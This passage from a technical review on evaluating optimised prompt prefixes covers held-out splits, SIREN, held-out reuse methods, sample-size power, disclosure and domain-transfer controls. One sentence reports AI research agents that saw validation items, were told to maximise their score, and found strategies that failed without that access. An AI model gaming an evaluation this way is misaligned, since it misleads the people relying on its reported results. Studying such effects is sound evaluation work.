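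A held-out test fails if the team dislikes the result and resumes the search, or tests five finalists on the held-out items and reports the best. The software library *evalci* adjusts p-values for every pair in such a comparison, including pairs a researcher might prefer not to report. The adjustment makes a false discovery less likely, but the best finalist's score is still too high.

The protocol also fails when the held-out set is tiny. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improves AI agents automatically and fixes the split before it starts. On its largest suite, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, a net gain of two held-out cases. If those were the only two whose result changed, a useless revision would improve both one time in four. The held-out gain is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that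 such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. The system's other held-out sets have only four to eight cases, so a single case changes the score by 12 to 25 points.

Zhang and colleagues show the same weakness on programming problems. They simulated 164 reports, each using 64 tasks to choose a sampling temperature and score it. With a single split, the reported scores were only 0.1 points too high on average, but the typical report missed the reference value by more than 4 points. Holding items out removes the upward bias, but a score on a few dozen tasks is still very uncertain.

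### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation makes better use of scarce items by repeating the whole search. The team divides the items into, say, five parts, runs the whole search on four of them, and scores the winning prefix on the fifth. It does this five times, holding out a different part each time, and averages the five scores.

The search has to happen inside each round, or every part will already have influenced the choice of prefix. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work by Cawley and Talbot showing that this kind of overfitting can be as large as the differences between the learning methods being compared.

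Zhang and colleagues ran nested cross-validation on 1,101 law questions with Qwen3-8B. They split the questions into five parts and used four random seeds for each, for a total of 20 complete searches. The winning prefixes averaged 32.4% on questions that were not used to find them.

That average supports a claim about the search procedure but doesn't establish the accuracy of any one prefix, because different rounds can produce different winners. If the team then runs a final search on all the items and deploys the result, nobody has tested that prefix on held-out items, and the average is only a forecast of how it will do. The main drawback is the amount of computation, which can be prohibitive if one search already takes thousands of model runs. Error bars are also hard to estimate, because the searches share most of their items and so aren't independent.

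### SIREN

SIREN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, avoids repeating the search. It begins when a single search has finished, freezes a shortlist of candidates, and scores all of them on a separate pool of items. It then works as follows:

1. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. Score each candidate on the scoring half and convert the scores into weights.
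3. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the held-out half.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.

The weights come from a softmax function. If candidate k scores sₖ on the scoring half, its weight is

qₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where τ is called the temperature. A low temperature gives almost all the weight to the top scorer, and a high one spreads it evenly. The weighted average is the expected score of a rule that picks one candidate at random, using the weights as probabilities.

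Always picking the top scorer, though more natural, makes the error bars unreliable. When two candidates are nearly tied, changing a few items can switch the winner, and the usual formulas don't account for that switch. In simulations of near ties, nominal 95% intervals for this rule contained the correct value as little as 89.8% of the time. With softmax weights at τ = 0.1, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

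To calculate the error bars, SIREN estimates how much each item affects the final number. An item has a direct effect when it is in the held-out half, and an indirect effect, through the weights, when it is in the scoring half. SIREN adds up the two effects for each item, multiplies each total by a random number from a normal distribution, and averages over items. Repeating this 2,000 times, which requires no further model runs, shows how much the estimate would vary with a different pool of items.

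An ordinary error bar around the top score can be badly wrong. In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, the conventional 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time, and whenever it missed, it was too high.

Zhang and colleagues then tried SIREN on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used 11 open models, two search methods and four search budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, which makes 176 combinations. One search method was random search, and the other was DSPy, a toolkit for optimising prompts. The table gives each reporting method's average difference from a common reference value, in percentage points:

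| Questions and search method | Highest score on the whole pool | Top scorer, one split | Top scorer, ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

In 167 of the 176 cases, SIREN also matched the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, compared with 109 cases for the highest score.

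### What the reference value measures

These results compare every method with the expected result of SIREN's own softmax rule. The other methods estimate a different quantity, the accuracy of the top scorer, so the comparison is weaker evidence for SIREN than it appears.

The difference is large because Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1 in these experiments. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the softmax gives the candidates nearly equal weights. Suppose one candidate scores 40% and nine others score 30%. The best candidate gets only exp(0.1), or about 1.105, times the weight of each of the others. Its share of the total is 10.9%, instead of the 10% from an even split. The rule's expected accuracy is 31.1%, almost the same as the plain average of 31.0%. If the 40% candidate really is that good, reporting 40% is correct, but the comparison with the reference would count 8.9 points of it as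 bias.

Something close to this happened with the model Qwen2.5-7B on maths, using random search and the smallest budget. The default prompt scored 32.5% and the best candidate 32.4%, while the reference value was 21.3%. By the softmax rule, tuning had lowered the model's score by 11 points. But when Zhang and colleagues chose the top scorer on one half of the items and tested it on the other, it averaged 32.3% over ten splits, so the best candidate's lead over the rest of the shortlist was almost entirely real.

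The ten-split column allows a rough correction for the whole table, because each of its scores comes from items that were not used in that choice. On average it is 1.0 points above the reference, and the highest score is 1.9 points above. So at least half of the highest score's apparent bias is a real advantage over the softmax rule. Selection inflation accounts for about 0.8 points at most, and perhaps less, since choosing on the whole pool should work slightly better than choosing on half of it.

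In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare each method with a target that matches its own rule. The highest score missed its target by only 0.22 points on average, and SIREN missed by 0.24. Both were right about the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. This comparison is fairer, but it treats the items in the pool as the entire population. By that standard, the highest score can never be too low, and error due to chance in which items the pool contains isn't counted. The true inflation of the highest score is therefore probably more than 0.22 points.

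SIREN's arithmetic is correct for the rule it evaluates, but that rule draws a prefix almost at random from a shortlist, and few developers would deploy a prefix chosen that way. A temperature of 0.01 would be closer to normal practice. At that temperature, a 1-point lead would multiply a candidate's weight by 2.7, and a 10-point lead by about 22,000. However, the error bars would be less reliable when candidates' scores are nearly tied.

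SIREN is also conditional on one completed search, so it doesn't directly estimate how well the search procedure does on average. Zhang and colleagues ran ten searches on the law questions to check the difference. The softmax rule from one fixed search scored 0.5 points lower than the average of the ten winners, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +1.9 points. They conclude that this interval is too wide to show that the two scores agree to within 1 point.

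### Reusing a held-out set

A held-out set normally supports only one test, because the result can then influence the choice of the next prefix. Several methods allow more tests by limiting what the searcher learns from each one. How much detail the searcher sees matters a great deal. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, AI research agents that could see individual validation items and were told to maximise their score aggressively found strategies that didn't work without that access.

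Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions. It keeps the best score so far and, if a new entry beats that score by more than a set margin, reports the new score rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. The underlying idea, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle, is that a researcher only cares whether the latest attempt improved on the previous best. The Ladder blocks the majority-vote attack described earlier, which relies on learning which random lists scored slightly above 50%.

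With k adaptive tries on n items, the Ladder's error grows at most roughly as (log k/n)^(1/3), whereas the error of exact scores can grow as √(k/n). But the guarantee is weak for benchmarks of ordinary size, since for 100 tries on 1,000 items, the bound in Blum and Hardt's proof ensures only that the best score has a 95% probability of being within about 33 points of the truth. The Ladder usually does far better. In a deliberate attack, its scores were only slightly biased, and on real entries from a Kaggle competition, its ranking was very close to Kaggle's.

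The Ladder assumes developers have one score to improve, but developers working on a suite of ten tasks usually look at all ten. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that if a mechanism must track the best score under every weighting of several criteria, the number of items it needs can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. In simple attacks on the Open LLM benchmark, the attacker falsely took first place in at least 61% of trials.

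Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, lets the searcher use a training set freely but restricts access to a separate held-out set. For each query about a candidate, it compares the scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out items. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering queries. A searcher who mostly finds genuine improvements can therefore make many queries, while one who keeps overfitting the training set soon has to stop. The added noise also makes small gains harder to detect.

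REUSE, a recent method from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), reveals even less to the search, only whether a candidate replaced the current system and, if so, which one. It takes the items where the candidate and the current system get different results, and calculates how likely fair coin flips would be to favour the candidate at least as strongly. The test gets stricter as the search goes on, because the decisions so far could have led to a growing number of candidates. If the items affected the search only through these decisions, then with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%, every replacement is a real improvement.

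The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2d × ln(2/δ)/n),

where d is the fraction of items on which the two systems differ and δ is the error allowance for that comparison. Take 1,000 items, a d of 10%, eight candidates per round and an overall error rate of 5%. In the first round, REUSE can detect a gain of about 3.8 points. By round 50, after five replacements, the gain has to be about 9.2 points. A team can lower both figures by choosing a single candidate on other data before each test.

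Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies types of forest. A language model suggested up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. With other methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement, compared with none under REUSE. The final programs from REUSE were within 0.04 points of those from the best alternative, so the false improvements did little lasting harm in this experiment, and the benefit of REUSE was in knowing which improvements were real.

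### How many held-out items a gain needs

Even with a perfect split, a held-out set can be too small to detect a real gain. The chance of detecting a real gain of a given size is called the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For right-or-wrong marks from one run per item, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²)/g²,

where g is the true gain as a fraction and d is the share of items on which the two prefixes get different marks. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. For a gain of 1 point and a disagreement rate of 10%, this gives

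n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0001)/0.0001 ≈ 7,800 items.

Halving the gain takes about four times as many items, and doubling the disagreement rate takes twice as many:

| True gain | 6% of marks differ | 10% differ | 20% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 18,800 | 31,400 | 62,800 |
| 1 point | 4,700 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 1,200 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 180 | 310 | 620 |

Most benchmarks are much smaller than a 1-point gain requires. At a disagreement rate of 10%, the smallest gains they can detect with 80% power are as follows:

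| Benchmark | Items | All items held out | Half held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.8 points | 9.3 points |
| MedBullets (medical exam questions) | 308 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 446 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| MMLU-Pro law questions | 1,101 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Ten tasks with 1,000 items each | 10,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Gao and colleagues tested invented web addresses, which raised the score by half a point on about 10,000 items. At this disagreement rate, reliably detecting a gain of that size would take about 30,000 items. A search on GSM8K can use the separate training problems for selection and keep the whole test set for the final comparison. Splitting HumanEval would leave too few items to detect anything but a very large gain.

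A team can estimate d before the final test by comparing two prefixes on the selection set. If sampling causes many of the disagreements, averaging several runs per item lets the team use fewer items, as Wang's results suggest. Paraphrases of one question count as a group, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) names McNemar's test, a form of the item-by-item comparison described earlier, for the final comparison. If switching prefixes turns 60 wrong answers right and 40 right answers wrong, the test statistic is (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 2.0, and the p-value is about 0.05. The number of items that get the same mark with both prefixes doesn't affect this result.

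Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. Suppose a prefix truly adds 1 point, and the marks with and without it differ on 10% of 1,000 items. The measured gain then has a standard error of 1 point. It will be significantly positive only about 17% of the time, and in those cases it will average 2.5 points. If developers report only significant gains, they will overstate the real benefit more than twofold on average, even if every test used held-out items.

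A non-significant result on a small set doesn't show that a prefix is useless. To show that, a team would have to say in advance what gain would be too small to matter, and then collect enough items to rule out anything larger.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a claimed gain only if they know how the search reached it. A report should give at least:

- **The number of candidates.** This includes discarded prefixes and ones that people tried by hand. Without it, nobody can calculate the chance baseline.
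- **The search budget.** Rounds, tokens or money will do, with the same figures for any rival model or method, so that readers can see whether one side searched harder.
- **The selection rule.** The report should say which score decided the winner, when the search stopped, and whether the team fixed both in advance.
- **The items seen.** Readers need to know which items a person or optimiser could read, which supplied only scores, and how many times anyone used the held-out set.
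- **The starting prompt's score on the same held-out items.** Readers need this to calculate the gain. Item-by-item marks for both prompts let others rerun the test.

Leech and colleagues also recommend reporting inference settings such as the sampling temperature, because outsiders can't reproduce a score without them. They suggest registering the analysis before running it, which they say is easier for an evaluation than for model design, because design is less predictable. A team searching for a prefix could publish the starting prompt, the selection rule and the list of held-out items before trying any candidates.

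## Testing a prefix in domains it was not chosen on

When a benchmark is split at random, the two halves contain different items but cover the same topics, use the same answer format, reflect the same labelling habits and are scored by the same judge. A prefix can raise the score by exploiting any of these shared features, and it will pass a held-out test because the held-out half has them too.

Suppose a model is unsure about 20% of the items in a yes-or-no benchmark and gets half of those right by guessing. If the annotators answered "no" to 70% of those items, a prefix that makes the model answer "no" when unsure will raise its score by about 4 points on any random half of the benchmark. On a benchmark where the annotators answered "yes" to 70% of such items, the same prefix would lower the score by about 4 points.

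Answer formats are just as easy to exploit. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) counts a good move in the wrong format as an error, so a prefix that only corrects the format can raise the score without improving the moves.

A domain-separated test changes some of these shared features. It uses topics, tasks or benchmarks that played no part in choosing the prefix.

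### A ladder of distance

The tests below run roughly from the nearest to the farthest.

| New element | Example | What a gain here shows |
|---|---|---|
| Items | More questions from the same benchmark | The gain isn't just luck with the selection items |
| Topics | Questions about subjects absent from the search | It doesn't depend on facts or vocabulary from those subjects |
| Format | Free answers instead of multiple choice | It doesn't come from tidier answers or a habit of picking one letter |
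| Benchmark for the same ability | Another team's questions, labels and judge | The prefix improves the ability, not just the fit to one benchmark |
| Domain | Legal questions after a search on maths | The prefix helps with different kinds of work |
| Language | The same requests in Korean | It doesn't depend on the language of the search |
| Model | The same prefix on another company's model | It doesn't just correct one model's particular mistakes |

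The order is only approximate, and passing a far test doesn't guarantee passing a nearer one. For example, a prefix might work in Korean but fail when the answer format changes. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a failure.

### A research agent on new topics

Lumer and colleagues carefully test their agent on new topics. One part of the agent plans and writes a report, and the other searches a fixed collection of documents. A report scores 0 if its answer is wrong and up to 1 if its answer is right, depending on whether its links work, the cited pages are relevant and support its claims, and the citations are numbered properly.

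GEPA rewrote the system prompts of both parts, using 24 tasks for training and 24 for validation. The test had 500 tasks on 254 topics, and no topic appeared in more than one of the three sets. In the first run, the average reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on validation, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on the test. Two more runs with different random seeds gave the same pattern:

| Run | Validation gain | Test gain | Shortfall |
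|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

All three test gains are much larger than noise would explain. In the first run, the 95% interval for the test gain was 0.051 to 0.107, with 287 tasks improving and 147 getting worse. But the validation gain from that run was 2.6 times the test gain, so reporting it would have overstated the benefit.

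The answer key to the training questions, which made up nearly half of the winning prompt, can't explain the shortfall, because the validation questions were on other topics. The key also didn't help on the questions it covered. The winning prompt gained 0.090 on the 24 training questions, about as much as on new topics. The key covered half of the training topics, and questions on those topics gained 0.089, compared with 0.090 for the rest.

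The samples are small, and the answer key had little room to help because the agent already got about 22 of the 24 answers right with its starting prompt. An answer key could help much more where the model often doesn't know the answer.

New topics don't explain much of the shortfall either. On 96 fresh questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.112, and the difference between that and 0.079 is within the noise. Lumer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to selecting on only a few tasks with a noisy judge, which is plausible given its size. The change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks, so a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of 0.065. If the six rewrites in the first run were equally good, the highest measured gain would overstate the true gain by about 0.06, which is half of that run's shortfall. The adaptive search may account for some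 of the rest, and the validation tasks may have been easier to improve.

In a further experiment, the optimiser received only a single overall score instead of separate comments on links, relevance and factual support. The average test gain fell from +0.075 to −0.021. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gain transfers because of the detailed feedback, though they call the result directional because each version had only two runs. One of the two single-score runs may have found no improvement, in which case the negative average comes from one bad prompt.

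The useful part of the winning prompt was a short list of rules: put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. Deleting the answer key from the prompt reduced its gain on 100 test tasks from 0.083 to 0.047, a difference within the noise.

Such rules should work for any news topic, but they also closely resemble the criteria for scoring the reports, and the test used the same scoring. As a partial check on the scoring, Lumer and colleagues had another company's model judge 12 test tasks, and the gain persisted.

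### New formats and new benchmarks

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how changes of format affect activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations instead of its input. They chose the steering strength once, on separate calibration data, and kept it fixed while they reworded the template, added a role instruction, translated the input or encoded it. In one test on hallucination, the score for the desired behaviour fell from 0.78 to 0.72 with a new template and to 0.67 with a role instruction. The same procedure would suit prefixes, with one prefix kept fixed across formats, because choosing a new one for each format would turn the test into another search.

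The chess study shows that two tests of the same ability can give very different results. Lesort and colleagues ran six optimisers on eight models, using 559 puzzles for the search and another 559 for the test. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, from 26.3% to 33.9% of test puzzles solved. They then had three of the improved models play short games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, and measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice. Flash Lite's average loss per move fell from 56.0 to 52.7 hundredths of a pawn, a change within the noise.

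Searching for forcing moves helps in puzzles, but many positions in a game have no forcing move. The games were also a weak test, because for the other two models a few moves that allowed checkmate dominated the averages and would have hidden a moderate improvement. Those models lost by checkmate in 15 of 60 games with the new prompts and 23 of 60 with the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new prompts do improve results on new puzzles, but whether they improve play in games remains open.

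Optimised prompts can also do worse than a simple one when the questions get harder. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They also optimised prompts on GSM8K and tested them on two other sets of maths problems. In 26 of 48 comparisons, prompts from two existing optimisers did worse than a plain instruction to reason step by step.

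The researchers attribute the losses to narrow rules that fix one training example, such as an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables. When their own optimiser discarded such rules, its prompts beat the plain instruction in 21 of 24 comparisons. However, the search used one model and the tests used four others, so the change of model may have caused some of the losses.

### One system prompt for many tasks

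A developer who wants a general system prompt can search on many tasks at once. Choi, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning*, took four tasks from each of five domains. Their method, MetaSPO, improves the instructions for each task, then rewrites the shared system prompt using errors from all the tasks. They tested it on 14 other tasks from the same domains with a small Llama model. The average scores were:

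| Domain | "You are a helpful assistant." | One prompt for all domains | A prompt for each domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 33.3 | 39.1 | 43.0 |
| Product reviews | 37.4 | 64.9 | 62.7 |
| Reasoning | 42.8 | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| Safety classification | 25.0 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Answers grounded in a given text | 13.4 | 8.6 | 16.4 |

The shared prompt raised the average over the 14 tasks from 32.2 to 41.4, but it made both grounding tasks worse, even though the search had included four tasks of that kind. A search for the best average can select a prompt that lowers scores in one domain if it raises them enough in others. So a report on a general prompt should give the score for each domain.

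Gains were larger on tasks that resembled those used in the search, with a correlation of 0.56 between gain and similarity. In a stricter test, Choi and colleagues searched on three domains, and the resulting prompt still beat the alternatives on domains left out of the search. But the advantage depends on what else a developer tunes. When Choi and colleagues also optimised the instructions for each test task, the lead of the per-domain prompts over the default shrank from about 12 points to 3.

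*SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of tasks, scoring system prompts assembled from 9,000 ready-made components on 42 benchmarks. The best prompts improved results by about 10% on new questions from those benchmarks, nearly as much as a separate optimised prompt for each task. This is strong evidence that the prompts work on new questions across many domains, but the search used all 42 benchmarks to choose them, so it isn't evidence about a new domain.

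### Leaving one task out

Gao and colleagues wrote an address for each task, so their results can't show whether an address chosen on some tasks would help on another. A leave-one-task-out test could show this with the same ten tasks:

1. Fix a list of candidates, such as the nine invented addresses.
2. Score the model on every task with no address and with each candidate.
3. Set one task aside. Among the addresses not written for it, find the one with the best average on the other nine tasks.
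4. On the task set aside, compare that address with no address and with the one written for the task.
5. Repeat until every task has had its turn, and average the results.

The two ARC tests share a topic and a URL prefix, so they should be held out together. With 1,000 items per task, step 2 requires 100,000 answers, and Gao and colleagues have already collected 20,000 of them. The rotation needs no further runs.

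Step 3 picks the address with the highest score on the nine tasks, so that score is inflated. If eight addresses are equally good and any two get different marks on 6% of 9,000 items, the highest score will be about 0.26 points too high. The score on the tenth task doesn't have this error because that task wasn't used to choose the address.

If the chosen prefix helps on new tasks about as much as a prefix written for them, the benefit probably comes from something general, such as a hint that the text is a quiz. If only the prefix written for those tasks helps, the benefit depends on matching the domain.

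The published zero-shot scores allow a small version of this test, with two addresses and four tasks. Whichever task is held out, scores on the other three favour factmonster.com over both 4chan.org and no address. Averaged across the four held-out tasks, its gain is 3.5 points.

### Why the domain is the unit

With four tasks, the 95% interval around that 3.5-point gain runs from about 0 to 6.9 points, however many questions each task has. The test is meant to predict the prefix's effect in a new domain, and results on ten thousand common-sense questions are almost no help in predicting its effect on law questions.

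Suppose the true gain varies between domains with variance τ², and the prefix changes the marks on a fraction d of the n items in each. The average gain over K domains then has a standard error of about

√((τ² + d/n)/K).

Adding items to each domain reduces only the second term. If τ is 1 point, d is 6% and each of ten domains has 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.40 points. Using ten times as many items per domain would reduce it to 0.33 points, while adding ten more domains would reduce it to 0.28.

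The gains from the invented addresses had a standard deviation of 0.96 points across tasks. With that much variation, a t-test has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of the following size:

| Domains | Detectable average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.4 |

A test on ten domains can therefore detect a gain of about 1 point, twice what Gao and colleagues measured. Confirming a half-point gain would take about 30 domains. The change on any single new domain is even less certain, with a 95% range of −1.8 to +2.8 points based on their ten results. Rotating which domains are held out would give slightly less certain results than these figures suggest, because every round would choose its prefix on mostly the same domains.

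Related tasks shouldn't count as separate domains. The shared prompt from MetaSPO gained 9.2 points on average over 14 tasks, and a t-test that treats the tasks as independent gives p < 0.01. But three of the 14 are review tasks, with gains of 25 to 32 points. Averaging within each of the five domains first gives a gain of 8.3 points and p ≈ 0.19. The prompt clearly helped with reviews, but five domains are too few to show that it would help in a sixth.

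### New languages

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, define a measure of how well steering carries over from English. Each steered answer gets marks from 0 to 2 for expressing the intended concept (C), for relevance to the request (I) and for fluency (F). They combine the marks as

O = 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

with O set to 0 if any mark is 0. An answer that expresses the concept clearly and fluently but is only loosely relevant gets 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. Cross-lingual retention is then

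average gain in O in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish / gain in O in English,

where each gain is relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

Short steering texts written by a language model and placed before the request had a retention of 1.00 on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.95 on a 9-billion-parameter one. Most methods that alter activations did worse on the smaller model, with retention as low as 0.43.

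A retention of 1.00 can still hide changes. With the prefixes, the smaller model expressed the concept slightly more strongly in the other languages, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.11 to 0.20 marks. Averaging four languages can also hide a failure in one of them.

Selection also distorts the retention ratio by inflating the English gain. If a prefix truly adds 2 points in every language, but choosing it on English items has raised its measured English gain to 4, retention will be 0.5 even though the prefix works equally well in every language. The English gain should therefore be measured on held-out items. Yang, Jiang and colleagues chose the strength of the adjustable methods on the English evaluation set itself, and they acknowledge that this may be optimistic. Because the steering texts had no strength to tune, the comparison slightly favours the steering texts.

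The English system prompts from *SPRIG* also produced significant gains on four of five multilingual benchmarks that the search hadn't used. One of the four is a translation of MMLU, which was among the 42 benchmarks in the search, so it tests a new language but not a new domain.

### New models

Marchenko and Somov found four prompts whose gains did not carry over to two other models, but other results are mixed. When Lesort and colleagues tried seven chess prompts on models they hadn't been optimised for, performance improved in 31 of the 49 pairings and got worse in 16. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model harmed five of the seven others, while a prompt optimised for a much weaker model helped all seven. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), prompts made for the model in use added 3.5 points on average, compared with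 1.3 for prompts made for other models.

General system prompts can also lose their gains on models they weren't optimised for. The larger gains from *SPRIG* didn't carry over to other models of similar size, and on bigger models in the same family its system prompts alone brought no significant gain. MetaSPO's prompts transferred better. On review and reasoning tasks, the prompt optimised for a small Llama model raised Qwen 2.5's score from 58.2 to 68.3, although a prompt optimised for Qwen reached 73.2.

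### Which test a claim needs

A prefix chosen for one job often has no reason to work on another. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), a prompt optimised for redacting text scored 0.0 on a fact-checking benchmark. The paper calls this the desired pattern, since instructions for one task shouldn't suit a task with a different structure. Using one prompt for every task can also hurt performance. In *CrossPT* (2025), which trains prompts as numerical vectors instead of words, a single prompt shared by all tasks scored lower and less consistently than combinations of shared and task-specific prompts.

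So the necessary test depends on the claim. A company that says a prefix helps with its own support tickets needs to test it only on new tickets, preferably from a later month. A claim about cited reports on any news topic requires tests on new topics, which Lumer and colleagues provided. A claim that a prefix improves chess play requires tests on games as well as puzzles. A general-purpose system prompt needs testing in domains that the search did not use and in the languages its users write in.

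Even if a developer claims only that a prefix helps in one domain, they should test whether it does harm on the other kinds of requests users will send. They can skip this test only if something reliably removes the prefix for those requests.

Gao and colleagues claim that a suitable address helps on a known kind of task. A poor result in the leave-one-task-out test wouldn't refute this, because that test moves an address to a task it wasn't written for. The right test would use new tasks, each with an address that somebody writes before seeing any scores. About 30 tasks would be enough to detect a gain of half a point.

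## Controls that separate a steering signal from a lucky string

A prefix can raise scores on new items, and even in new domains, for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The address factquizmaster.com might help because it suggests a quiz, because any extra line at the top changes the model's answers, or because one of its tokens happens to have a useful effect. Each control below changes only one part of the experiment.

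| Control | Rival explanation | Result that counts against steering | In the MeCo experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense of equal length | Any extra text changes the score | The nonsense helps as much | Missing |
| The same tokens, shuffled | Single words cause the gain, whatever the sentence means | The shuffled text helps as much | Missing |
| A prefix predicted to hurt | Any prefix of this type helps | It helps too | 4chan.org, on four tasks |
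| A family of prefixes with the same meaning | One string has a lucky quirk | The other members don't help | Missing |
| The same prefix on a model trained without labels | The prefix helps any model, so label training is irrelevant | That model gains as much | Invented addresses, on ten tasks |
| An equal search against a random target | Any search of this size finds a string with some effect | Its winner does as much | Not needed, as there was no search |

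### Nonsense, shuffled words and opposed prefixes

Meaningless text can change accuracy a lot. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), filler such as spaces, full stops and line breaks raised accuracy on MMLU and ARC by up to 12.4 points. That figure is the largest from many combinations of model, filler and length, so selection probably inflated it. However, smaller models tended to benefit from almost any filler.

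The effect of filler depends on where it goes. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports better maths scores with meaningless tokens between the system prompt and the question, and no gain in three other positions. On the tasks in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler helped between the question and the answer but not before the question. A nonsense control should therefore go in the same position as the real prefix. It should also have the same number of tokens, because a random string of letters usually splits into more tokens than English words of the same length.

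One nonsense string isn't enough as a control, because different strings can affect accuracy very differently. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares 17 kinds of filler on four-digit multiplication. With ten worked examples, Qwen3-235B got 90.6% right without filler. Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 points, while lists of animals or fruits cut accuracy to almost zero. A developer whose only control was a list of animals would mistake any harmless prefix for a highly effective one. It is safer to compare the prefix with many nonsense strings and with no prefix at all. If the real prefix is no better than 19 nonsense strings, it has only a 1-in-20 chance of beating them all.

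For a model trained with source labels, a nonsense URL also tests whether a prefix helps just by restoring a familiar format. Gao and colleagues trained MeCo for 90% of its run on documents that began with a `URL:` line, so any such line might help in this way. Their experiment with random strings doesn't settle the question, because it changed the labels in training and not the prefix at test time.

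Shuffling is most useful for sentences and optimised token strings. *ContextBench* (2025) describes a search that succeeded through the wrong meaning of a word. The task was to rewrite one sentence in a story about a healthcare plan so that the model would predict that economists call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search found "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which raises the probability of "rash" by suggesting a skin complaint. Shuffling these words would probably leave the effect intact, which would show that it didn't depend on the sentence as a whole. Shuffling the words of a web address shows much less, because a shuffled address such as masterfactquiz.com still suggests a quiz.

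An opposed prefix is a stronger control because it tests a prediction that could fail, namely that the model will score lower with it than with the chosen prefix. In Gao and colleagues' test, the model scored higher with a trivia site's address than with 4chan.org on all four zero-shot tasks, by an average of 5.1 points. That gap would be about four standard errors even if the two sets of scores came from different questions. Both prefixes were web addresses in the same format, so the format alone can't explain the gap.

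The control doesn't show which of the two addresses caused the gap between their scores. Compared with no prefix, the trivia site's address raised scores by 3.5 points on average, and 4chan.org lowered them by 1.7. A prefix can also lower scores just by disrupting the model, as the trivia about honey and dolphins did in GEPA's search for a bad prompt. Adding a neutral address, such as a plumber's website, would give a baseline. If it raised scores as much as the trivia site did, the gain would come from having an address at all, and only the loss from 4chan.org would depend on content.

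### The placebo-adjusted gain

Gao and colleagues' other control was a standard model, trained without labels and given the same invented addresses. Its change is the placebo effect to subtract:

(57.2 − 56.7) − (55.8 − 55.7) = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 points.

Of the headline improvement of 1.5 points, only these 0.4 points are evidence that label training makes a model easier to steer.

The adjustment changes which tasks look like successes:

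| Task | MeCo's change | Standard model's change | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Easy | −1.5 | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | +1.4 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| HellaSwag | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +1.6 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
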